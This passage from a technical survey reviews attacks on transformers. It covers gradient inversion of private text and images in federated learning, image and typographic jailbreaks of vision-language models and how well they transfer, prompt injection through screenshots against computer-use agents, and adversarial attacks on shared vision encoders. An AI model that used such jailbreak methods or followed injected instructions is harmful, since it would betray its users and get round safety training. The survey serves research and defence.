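TAG, an attack developed for text, also worked on images, where it scored slightly higher than *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and well above *Inverting Gradients*. The near-perfect scores come from a small model that cuts each picture into only four patches. On ImageNet even APRIL scored below 0.1, although Lu and colleagues could see colours and shapes in many of the results.

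In theory, the gradient identity also gives a more direct way to recover an image from a standard ViT. The patch embedding is a linear layer, so its gradient is Xᵀ · ∂L/∂E_pos, where X holds the raw pixels and E_pos the position embeddings of the 196 patches. For a single image, the client sends both gradients, and the server can solve for the pixels if the rows of the position gradient are linearly independent, whatever layers follow. Rounding errors could prevent this in practice, and the method fails for batches or when the client freezes the patch embedding.

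As a defence, Lu and colleagues proposed using fixed position embeddings, or keeping the gradient of learned ones on the client's machine. In their tests, the search then found "twin data", meaning scrambled images that produce almost the same gradients as the real image. The server had fewer numbers to match, but that alone doesn't explain the result. In one model, the position embeddings accounted for only 6,528 of the 7.1 million parameters. Withholding the gradients of a whole layer, about 590,000 numbers, didn't produce twin data.

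### How well attacks on images work now

Valadi and colleagues tested a strong search-based attack on ImageNet models at 224 × 224 pixels under conditions that favoured the attacker: one image at a time, known labels and no dropout. The attack recovered a partial image with recognisable structure from Swin-T, but only faint overall colour from ConvNeXt-T, a CNN. With ViT-B/16 it produced only noise. In this test, the transformers were not consistently more or less vulnerable than the CNN.

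They suspect that the gradients of the resistant models contain too little information. For a ViT and a single image, the calculation above suggests otherwise, and their own diagnostic test partly supports this. In a ViT adapted to 32 × 32 pictures, they moved step by step from random noise towards the true image. About 91% of the time, the step towards the true image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps. The attack still failed, so the problem may be its search.

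Valadi and colleagues also excluded attacks that use prior knowledge of what photographs look like. One of these, GradViT (2022), guides its search with the internal statistics of a pre-trained CNN. They acknowledge that it can reconstruct 224 × 224 images from ViT gradients, and that the GradViT paper found ViTs more vulnerable than CNNs. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) instead trains a network to recover the inputs of a ViT's attention layers from the query, key and value gradients.

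Most clients today would fine-tune a pre-trained model, often with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + AB. The client then sends gradients for far fewer numbers than in full fine-tuning, and it usually leaves the position embeddings frozen. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that attacks on ViTs fine-tuned this way often recovered patches in the wrong places, much like the twin data.

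They then let the server specify a model with trainable position embeddings in every layer. Their attack searches the outputs of an image generator instead of all possible pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the added embeddings raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels, roughly a tenfold drop in squared pixel error. On photographs of faces, the ratio rose from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels. The embeddings helped much less without the generator, and the gain shrank at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

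Badiya and colleagues call this server honest but curious because it announces the design and the extra embeddings also improve accuracy. That stretches the term, since the server chose a design that leaks more. But the result shows that fixed positions protect clients only if the clients can insist on them.

### Testing every word in the vocabulary

*DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that recovers whole batches of text exactly. It starts from the gradient of the query weight matrix in the first attention layer, Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Q. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all such sums. If the batch has fewer tokens than each input vector has entries, and ∂L/∂Q has full rank, the columns have the same span as the inputs.

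The server can then test each word in the vocabulary. It computes the word's embedding z and the distance from z to the nearest point in the span:

‖z − proj(z)‖

A distance of almost zero means the word was in the batch. For example, if two private tokens have the embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), their span is the plane of vectors whose third entry is the sum of the other two. A word with the embedding (1, 1, 1) is 0.58 away from that plane, so the server can rule it out.

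For a batch of 32 texts, this test cut the candidates for the opening token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A similar test on the second attention layer left only the correct 32.

The server can also use the second layer to recover the order of the tokens. In a GPT-style model, a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The server can therefore take a recovered opening, add each candidate token in turn, compute the resulting second-layer vector and keep the tokens whose vectors pass the test. The table shows how much of a set of film reviews the attack recovered, measured by ROUGE-1, the overlap in single tokens.

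| Model | Vector length | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100% | 98.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100% | 100% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

On two other datasets, the attack recovered 99.5% and 98.2% of batches of 128 from Llama 2. It breaks down once the number of tokens approaches the vector length, so larger models, which have longer vectors, leak more. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs made little difference, lowering recovery with 32 texts from 98.0% to 96.4%. This is consistent with the leak coming from the arithmetic of linear layers rather than from what the model has learned.

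BERT was harder to attack because each of its second-layer vectors depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. The attack recovered batches of one or two texts almost perfectly, but only 37.1% of the tokens in a batch of eight film reviews.

This test is possible because text has a fixed vocabulary, the same property that makes text awkward for search-based attacks. The span contains infinitely many vectors, but the server needs to check only 50,000 candidates, and a wrong word has almost no chance of lying exactly in the span. An image patch has 768 colour values of 256 levels each, which gives 256⁷⁶⁸ possible patches. Even if the server could check them all, the test wouldn't single out the right ones, because mixtures of the private patches can also lie in the span. The average of two patches is another possible patch, whereas the average of two word embeddings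 is almost never another word. An attack on images therefore needs another way to separate the private patches, such as position gradients or a generator.

### What rotary positions change

GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each word before attention, so DAGER's first test finds both the word and its position. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the queries and keys after the projections, so the input to the projections contains no position information and the first test finds only an unordered collection of words. This hinders the attacker little in Llama 2, because the second-layer test recovers the order.

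In a text encoder without the causal mask, it matters far more. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the recovered words could be arranged into two 16-token texts in about 1.3 × 10³⁵ ways. Its attack starts with random vectors that resemble word embeddings, adjusts them until they lie close to the spans in the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest words, so it doesn't have to list the arrangements.

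On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with rotary positions, the attack recovered 60.3% of the tokens from batches of 16 short texts. The order of the tokens was still hard to recover. For single texts of 256 tokens, the attack recovered 64.5% of the tokens but scored only 26.5% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of matches in the right order, allowing gaps.

Rotary position embeddings also have no learned parameters. A ViT that used only these would produce no position-embedding gradient, and APRIL would lose its main source of information. ViT-5 keeps learned position embeddings alongside the rotary ones, so clients training it would still send that gradient unless they froze the learned embeddings.

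### One attack on both kinds of model

*MineGrad* (2026) reports a LoRA attack that works on both language models and ViTs. For a batch of texts, the attack recovers averages of several word embeddings and searches the vocabulary for words that fit. On one dataset it found 99.7% of the tokens in batches of 8 and 45.9% in batches of 64. On CIFAR images, the reconstructions from a ViT were close to the originals.

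This is good evidence that the two kinds of model leak for the same reason. But according to Badiya and colleagues, MineGrad requires a malicious server that alters the weights. DAGER also works with LoRA, without altering the weights, because the gradient of the thin matrix A is Xᵀ times the gradient at its output. The batch must have fewer tokens than A has columns. With 256 columns, DAGER recovered 94 to 95% of the text.

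### Adding noise

Differential privacy is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee, and it applies equally to pixels and words. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The usual method for guaranteeing this limits each example's gradient to a maximum length (clipping), then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

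Clipping gradients does little on its own. When Badiya and colleagues clipped the gradients from their ViTs, the SSIM of the reconstructions was still 0.77, against 0.79 with no defence. Their attack compares only the directions of gradients, and clipping the overall gradient doesn't change its direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the SSIM to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03. In full training runs, stronger noise also made the model less accurate.

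Tiny amounts of noise stop DAGER's attack on text completely, so they seemed at first to be a sufficient defence. Kalikman and colleagues showed that DAGER failed because of a weakness in its exact test. They ran their attack on Gemma 3 4B with 16-token texts and measured recovery by ROUGE-1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
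| 0.00001 | 0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

Storing the gradients in a 16-bit format also defeated DAGER, but it lowered TIGER's recovery only from 99.1% to 94.5% for batches of four.

Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions from gradients defended with differential privacy. But they added noise without clipping, so their defence gave no formal privacy guarantee. They also found that Gemma's accuracy on a question-answering test barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest amount in the attack experiments. A client could therefore add much more noise than they used in the attacks, and larger batches would also help.

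### Hiding individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' gradients. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random matrix R. One sends g₁ + R and the other g₂ − R, so each message looks random, but R cancels when the server adds them.

The sum is still a gradient, as if one client had trained on everybody's data, so the identity still applies. The protection comes from the number of tokens. If each client trains on 32 texts of 12 tokens, ten clients together contribute 3,840 tokens, just under the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. DAGER's condition would still hold with ten clients but fail with twenty.

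Newer attacks target such combined gradients. *SOMP* (2026) searches for a small set of candidate texts whose gradients add up to the observed total, and it reports that its gains over earlier attacks are largest for long texts and large batches. Badiya and colleagues report that their image attack also works under secure aggregation. Secure aggregation doesn't hide the updated model from other participants, and *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) treats one of them, instead of the server, as the attacker.

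### Scrambling positions in both domains

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended a defence from images to text in *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models*. Their method shuffles some tokens during training and gives them all the same learned "unknown" position embedding. In text, it shuffles words only within short windows, which preserves the passage's overall order. The method slightly improved accuracy in both domains, but the best settings differed widely. DeiT-S did best with 3% of its patches shuffled, whereas BERT did well with about half its words shuffled.

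Against APRIL's equation-solving attack, the defence lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of images recovered from DeiT-S from 18.9 to 11.5 decibels. A control DeiT-S with no position embeddings leaked slightly better images (20.2 decibels) than the normal one, which is hard to explain because APRIL is supposed to depend on those embeddings. The defence made almost no difference against a search-based attack, lowering the ratio from 14.3 decibels to between 13.7 and 14.2.

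The text results look much stronger. With 90% of the words shuffled, TAG recovered 1.2% of the tokens from a small transformer, down from 41.8%. But with only 10% shuffled, a longer search recovered most of a patient's review of a doctor in readable form.

Ye and colleagues tested the text defence only against TAG. DAGER's first test should still find the words, because the server knows the "unknown" embedding and can add it to every vocabulary entry before checking.

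## Using images to attack models that also read text

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and words, so an attacker can use a picture to change what it writes. One common aim is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Pictures look well suited to this because pixels, unlike words, can be adjusted gradually.

Researchers also had good reason to expect such pictures to work on models the attacker couldn't inspect. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that adversarial text can transfer too. They optimised strings of near-nonsense on open language models, and the same strings jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

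### Image jailbreaks that stay with one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 VLMs and found almost no transfer. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite that combines various image encoders and language models, which let them vary one part at a time. They optimised each image to make harmful answers more likely whatever the request, then used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers to new requests.

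Every attack image worked against the model it was optimised on, typically within 500 steps. But images optimised on one of the 30 vision-language models had little or no effect on the other models, even those that shared its image encoder or language model.

Optimising against several models at once often improves transfer between classifiers, but it didn't here. Schaeffer and colleagues made three images, each optimised against a different set of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its set and on none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which they think may be because an image can vary in so many ways. A 512 × 512 picture has roughly 10^1,900,000 possible forms, compared with about 10^100 for the short strings in Zou's attack. With that many options, an optimiser can find an image that works on eight models but not on a ninth.

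The attack images transferred only between near copies of the same model. An image made to attack one VLM raised the harmfulness score of three others from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. Those three had the same starting weights as the attacked model and differed from it only in some additional training data. Transfer also weakened as a model continued training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the same VLM scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it.

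One of the near copies was unaffected even by attacking eight closely related models at once, which otherwise worked very well. Its encoder and language model started from the same weights as the others, but its developers trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, so the projector was an obvious possible cause.

### Changing the input or the representation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish data-space attacks, which change an input that all models share, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors inside a particular model. Text is a shared input, but a picture reaches the language model only as vectors from that VLM's own projector, so they argue that an adversarial picture acts like a representation-space attack.

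They prove the distinction for two simple networks. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and multiplies it by the output weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second uses the same vector, transformed by an invertible matrix Q, with output weights that compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q cancels out when the second network multiplies the two, so both networks give the same output for every input. A data-space attack replaces x with x + δ, which is another input, so it affects both networks equally and transfers perfectly.

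A representation-space attack instead adds δ to the internal vector:

first network: w · (φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · δ

second network: w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ)

The effects are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, which an arbitrary Q won't satisfy. Suppose the first network has φ(x) = (1, 2) and w = (3, 1), and the second is the same network rotated by 90°, with φ̃(x) = (2, −1) and w̃ = (1, −3). Both networks output 5. Adding δ = (0.3, 0.1) to the internal vector raises the first network's output to 6 but leaves the second's at 5, because 1 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.

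Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much of an attack survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging δ of a given length points along w. The ratio of the effect on the second network to the effect on the first is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. R therefore averages zero, and the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is

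E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, the vector length in Llama 2 7B, this is about 1.2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

The proof doesn't quite explain the puzzle, though, because an image file is also an input that every VLM shares. The first half of the proof implies that if two VLMs computed the same function of picture and question, the same adversarial picture would fool both, however different their projectors. The explanation therefore also requires VLMs that respond similarly to ordinary pictures to respond differently to strange ones, and only experiments can establish that they do. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

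### Tests on trained networks

Their first experiment used ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or almost as well, on the other networks as on the ones they were made for. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the network they were made for but had far less effect on others, though changes to the first layer sometimes transferred a little. Making these internal perturbations larger or optimising them on up to seven networks didn't help them transfer. ResNets have no attention, so the difference between the two kinds of attack isn't specific to transformers.

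For language models, the group used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that don't correspond to words in the vocabulary and are placed before the user's text. The group tested eight models in three sets, matching the vector length within each set so that a soft prompt made for one model would fit the others. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on the rest. Their strength varied a good deal between runs even on the model attacked, so this result is less clear than the one for classifiers.

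The third experiment went back to VLMs but attacked them with text. The group optimised a text string on two of 16 Prismatic models at a time and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and were often higher when the target shared a language model with the models used to optimise the string. The choice of image encoder made little difference, as expected, because the group gave the models no images. In effect, the experiment tested the language models inside the VLMs, but it showed that Prismatic models don't resist every kind of transferred attack.

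Representation-space attacks should transfer between models whose internal vectors point in similar directions. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts now transferred consistently between versions. For the same text, the vectors of any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

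A second measure, CKA, was less informative. It compares two models by how each arranges many examples relative to one another, ignoring rotations. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Two models can apparently organise information in much the same way and still not share soft prompts, which would be consistent with the proof if their vectors are rotated relative to each other.

The group then bypassed the projector by taking the vectors it had produced from a picture and optimising them against only the language model that received them. These altered vectors did transfer to other VLMs. This is the best evidence that the projector causes the failure to transfer, and it is consistent with the earlier failure on the VLM whose projector was trained separately. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, suggests that mismatched connections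 between components could serve as a "natural defense".

Text attacks may also need similar representations to transfer between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) compared 33 text jailbreaks on 20 language models and found that they transferred more between models with more similar representations. Training one model on another's harmless answers made it more like the other and increased transfer. Jailbreaks that asked the model to adopt a persona also transferred far more often than ones written in cipher. A shared vocabulary is therefore not enough, because the models must also process the words similarly.

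### Stronger image attacks

If the projector made transfer impossible, a better optimiser shouldn't help. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried one in *FORCE*. They found that changing the source model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could stop an ordinary image jailbreak from working. These images relied heavily on features in early layers and on fine-grained patterns that had little effect on other models. The FORCE method favours images that keep working when these details change.

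The group used LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with a CLIP encoder, to make 100 images per request, and counted a request as a success if any of its images worked on the target. The table compares FORCE with plain PGD on two sets of harmful requests. In one set, HADES, each request comes with a related picture, which the attack uses as its starting image.

| Target | AdvBench, PGD | AdvBench, FORCE | HADES, PGD | HADES, FORCE |
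|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.2% | 43.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 25.6% | 27.9% | 48.7% | 49.2% |
| Idefics3 | 29.8% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1.2% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 2.7% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The figures for the first three models don't show that Schaeffer and colleagues were wrong, because they have no baseline. A model that answered a harmful request 1% of the time, regardless of the image, would have a 63% chance of being counted as broken after 100 independent tries. In separate tests without any attack, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of AdvBench requests on a single try. FORCE usually beat PGD, so better optimisation helps somewhat, but the gains are small and the commercial models of 2025 mostly resisted the attacks.

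Lin and colleagues attribute the low attack success on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL to early fusion, a design in which one model learns from text and images together from the start. Neither model fits that description, because each attaches a separate image encoder to a language model. Qwen2.5-VL uses an MLP projector to do this, as LLaVA does. Stronger safety training could explain the difference just as well.

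*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of transfer. Its method, UltraBreak, uses a single source model, Qwen2-VL, to produce one image for all requests. During optimisation, it randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image, and favours smooth patterns over isolated pixels. It also rewards answers with the intended meaning rather than requiring exact words.

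The attack changes the wording of the request as well as adding a picture, so the results need two baselines. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

| Target | No attack | Altered wording only | With an image optimised without the constraints | With the UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source model) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
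| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

The wording accounted for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA-1.6, while the image accounted for most of it on the other models. An image made on Qwen2-VL raised GLM-4.1V's compliance from 2% to 30%, even though GLM-4.1V is from a different developer and has its own projector. The unconstrained image had high success on the source model and much less on most of the others, the same pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues had found.

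The constraints also made shapes resembling writing appear in the image, which had no visible structure without them. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because VLMs generally learn to read text in pictures. They didn't test this directly, for instance on a VLM that can't read. If they are right, very different projectors can pass on the same message when the picture contains something that all the models have learned to recognise.

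This rules out the strongest form of Gupta's explanation, that images can't transfer without aligned projectors. A weaker form is still possible, that optimised noise exploits quirks of one model's representation unless something forces it towards features that other models share. Attacks from CNNs to ViTs also transferred poorly until researchers found ways to average out the source model's quirks. Images that only make a VLM misperceive what they show also seem to transfer more easily, since *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks made on stand-in vision-language components often work on complete assistants.

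In a test with milder requests, UltraBreak raised the average success rate on three small commercial models from 20% to 32%. The strongest result was 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 28% with no attack. All three models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on those.

### Models trained on both from the start

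Chameleon, a Meta model trained on text and images together, offers another test of the explanation because it has no separate encoder and projector. Its tokenizer turns each picture into 1,024 codes from a fixed vocabulary, and the transformer processes these like word tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*.

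Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so image attacks are difficult for the same reason as text attacks. Researchers got around this by training a small network as a smooth approximation of the tokenizer and using its gradients to adjust the pixels.

Images made this way produced harmful answers to about 70% of requests on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 64% for optimised text and 2.5% with no attack. They also took about a third as much computation as the optimised text. But in those tests the smooth network still replaced the last step of the real tokenizer. When the real tokenizer was fully restored, one version of the attack fell to 0% and the other to 47.5%, so the advantage over text disappears for an attacker who can only submit pictures.

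The version of the image attack that still worked on Chameleon 7B had no success on Chameleon 30B. On LLaVA-1.6 its success rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% with no attack. Optimised text succeeded more often, with rates of up to 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6 and 6.3% on Chameleon 30B.

This doesn't fit well with Gupta's explanation, which credits the transfer of text attacks partly to a shared, discrete tokenizer. The two Chameleon models use the same image tokenizer, so both receive the same sequence of codes for a given picture. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models represent those codes differently. That is possible, but the test provides little evidence either way, because text attacks barely worked on the larger model either. That model refused 98.8% of harmful requests without an attack, and Chameleon models also refuse many harmless ones.

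Rando and colleagues found that a defence trained only on text also helped protect a model against image attacks. The defence, Circuit Breakers, is a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. It reduced the success rate of images optimised for individual requests from about 70% to between 0 and 4%. Text attacks still succeeded 10% of the time. However, the defended model often produced gibberish.

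A filter that looks for improbable text didn't work against adversarial images. Optimised strings are improbable under a language model and raise the average perplexity of the prompt, but the adversarial images had lower perplexity than ordinary pictures. Circuit Breakers did work against image attacks, probably because it acts on the output the model is about to produce, which can be the same whether a picture or a sentence led to it, while the filter acts on the input, where text and images still differ.

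### Writing in the picture

An attacker can also put words in the picture, as with the apple labelled "iPod". Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described such typographic attacks on CLIP in 2021. The worst result there was a wrong label, but in a VLM the language model reads the words, which can then work as a request or an instruction.

FigStep, an attack published in 2023, uses this to get round refusals. It presents part of a harmful request as writing in an image, where safety training on typed text may be less effective. It needs no gradients and no access to the model. Cui and colleagues compared it with UltraBreak on SafeBench, another set of harmful requests:

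| Target | No attack | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 69.5% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.3% | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 47.9% | 88.3% |

Readable text in an image worked about as well as the optimised image on most models, and better on two of them. It reduced compliance on LLaVA-1.6, perhaps because that model reads pictures less well or because the typed request was already enough to get it to comply. FigStep needs a new picture for each request, but making one takes little effort.

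These attacks transfer because the sentence in the picture means the same thing to every model that can read it, so the attacker doesn't have to find a pattern that works across several projectors. In Gupta's terms, legible writing behaves like data even though it arrives as pixels. The weakness comes from teaching a model both to read images and to answer requests, so a VLM built from CNNs could have it too.

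### Prompt injection through screenshots

Unlike a jailbreak, where the user wants the harmful answer, prompt injection makes the user the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model will process for the user, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it. This matters most for agents, which can send messages, run code or spend money. An agent that operates a computer often works from screenshots, so it may receive the attacker's instruction as a picture of text.

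How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

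If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The actual success rate was lower even after 200, which suggests that some tasks were easy to hijack and others very hard. The screenshot and text settings also differ in their tasks and in what the agent can do, so these results don't by themselves show that screenshots are more dangerous than text.

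Later models did much better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on any other agent safety test, with gains across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%, and a determined attacker may find scenarios that the test didn't cover.

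In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a comparison on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
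| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than attackers had against Opus 5 with 15 attempts. Schneier argues that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in particular cases. OpenAI has also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

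Developers' own reports on prompt injection are hard to compare. In a survey of documents from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, while OpenAI covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no results for Gemini 3.

These figures also don't separate instructions that an agent received as text from those it read in a screenshot. To measure the added risk from images, a developer would have to give the same agent the same malicious sentence in both forms, with the task and safeguards unchanged.

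## Attacks on vision encoders that many systems reuse

A jailbreak image has to steer a language model towards a particular kind of answer. An attacker who only wants a system to misinterpret a picture can ignore the language model and attack the image encoder. If the encoder is public, the attacker can compute gradients on an exact copy, and one altered picture may mislead every system that uses that encoder.

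### Which systems share an encoder

The table lists the encoders in some well-known open models.

| System | Image encoder |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP, or CLIP ViT-L in one version |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP |
| Some depth and segmentation models | DINOv2 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own ViT |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT |

The first four rows show encoders being reused across tasks and products. The last three models have encoders associated with their own developers, and makers of closed commercial models rarely say which encoders they use. An attack that needs the exact weights therefore threatens many open systems, but it is unclear whether it threatens the most widely used assistants.

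### Attacking the features instead of the task

An encoder f turns a picture x into features z = f(x), and a small task-specific network, the head, turns those into a label, a map or a caption. An ordinary attack follows the gradient back from the head's output. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, left the head out. Their attack uses PGD to minimise

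cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ)

where x′ is the altered picture and μ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders give all pictures similar features. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

The group compared attacks at a fixed level of distortion, a typical change of about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. The table shows results for a small DINOv2 encoder with two heads. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, is scored from 0 to 100 by how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

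| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| On the class token's features | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| On the patch tokens' features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Designed for classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Designed for segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Attacking the patch features did nearly as much damage as the attack designed for each task. Pulfer and colleagues also report that task-specific attacks affect other tasks much less. This holds for the segmentation attack, but the classification attack damaged segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did.

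The same method cut a DINOv2 retrieval system's score on its easiest queries from 82.1 to 0.6. Against PaliGemma, the attackers disturbed only the SigLIP features, without running the language model, and the caption score (CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions) fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, probably because a language model can often guess those answers.

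Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked the attention weights as well. With A and E for the clean picture's last-layer attention weights and its embedding, and A′ and E′ for those of the altered picture, the attack minimises

α Σ A · A′ − β ‖E − E′‖

The first term is small when patches attend to places they previously ignored. If a patch's clean weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the product is 0.66 when nothing changes and 0.17 when the weights become (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The second term pushes the embeddings apart. (The paper prints a plus sign there, which would pull them together, so it is presumably a slip.)

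With changes of at most 2/255, the attack fooled a ViT-B/16 classifier 98.4% of the time, against 99.9% for PGD, which needs the correct label. It also stopped CLIP from ranking a correct caption first for 99.8% of pictures in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For tasks that need more spatial detail, the limit was 8/255:

| Task and measure | No attack | Embedding only | Attention only | Both |
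|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation, overlap | 0.420 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Depth, error (higher is worse) | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attention is the better target for detailed tasks. The differences for captioning and segmentation support this, but Pulfer's attack on patch features nearly matched a dedicated segmentation attack without using the attention weights. Disturbing attention may be one good way to spoil the patch features. Pulfer's objective needs only a feature vector, so an attacker could apply it to a CNN too.

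### Shared weights or shared design

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so it is a clean way to separate the effects of the two. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images on three public encoders and tested them on fine-tuned copies. The table shows the copies' accuracy on those images, so a high figure means the attack failed.

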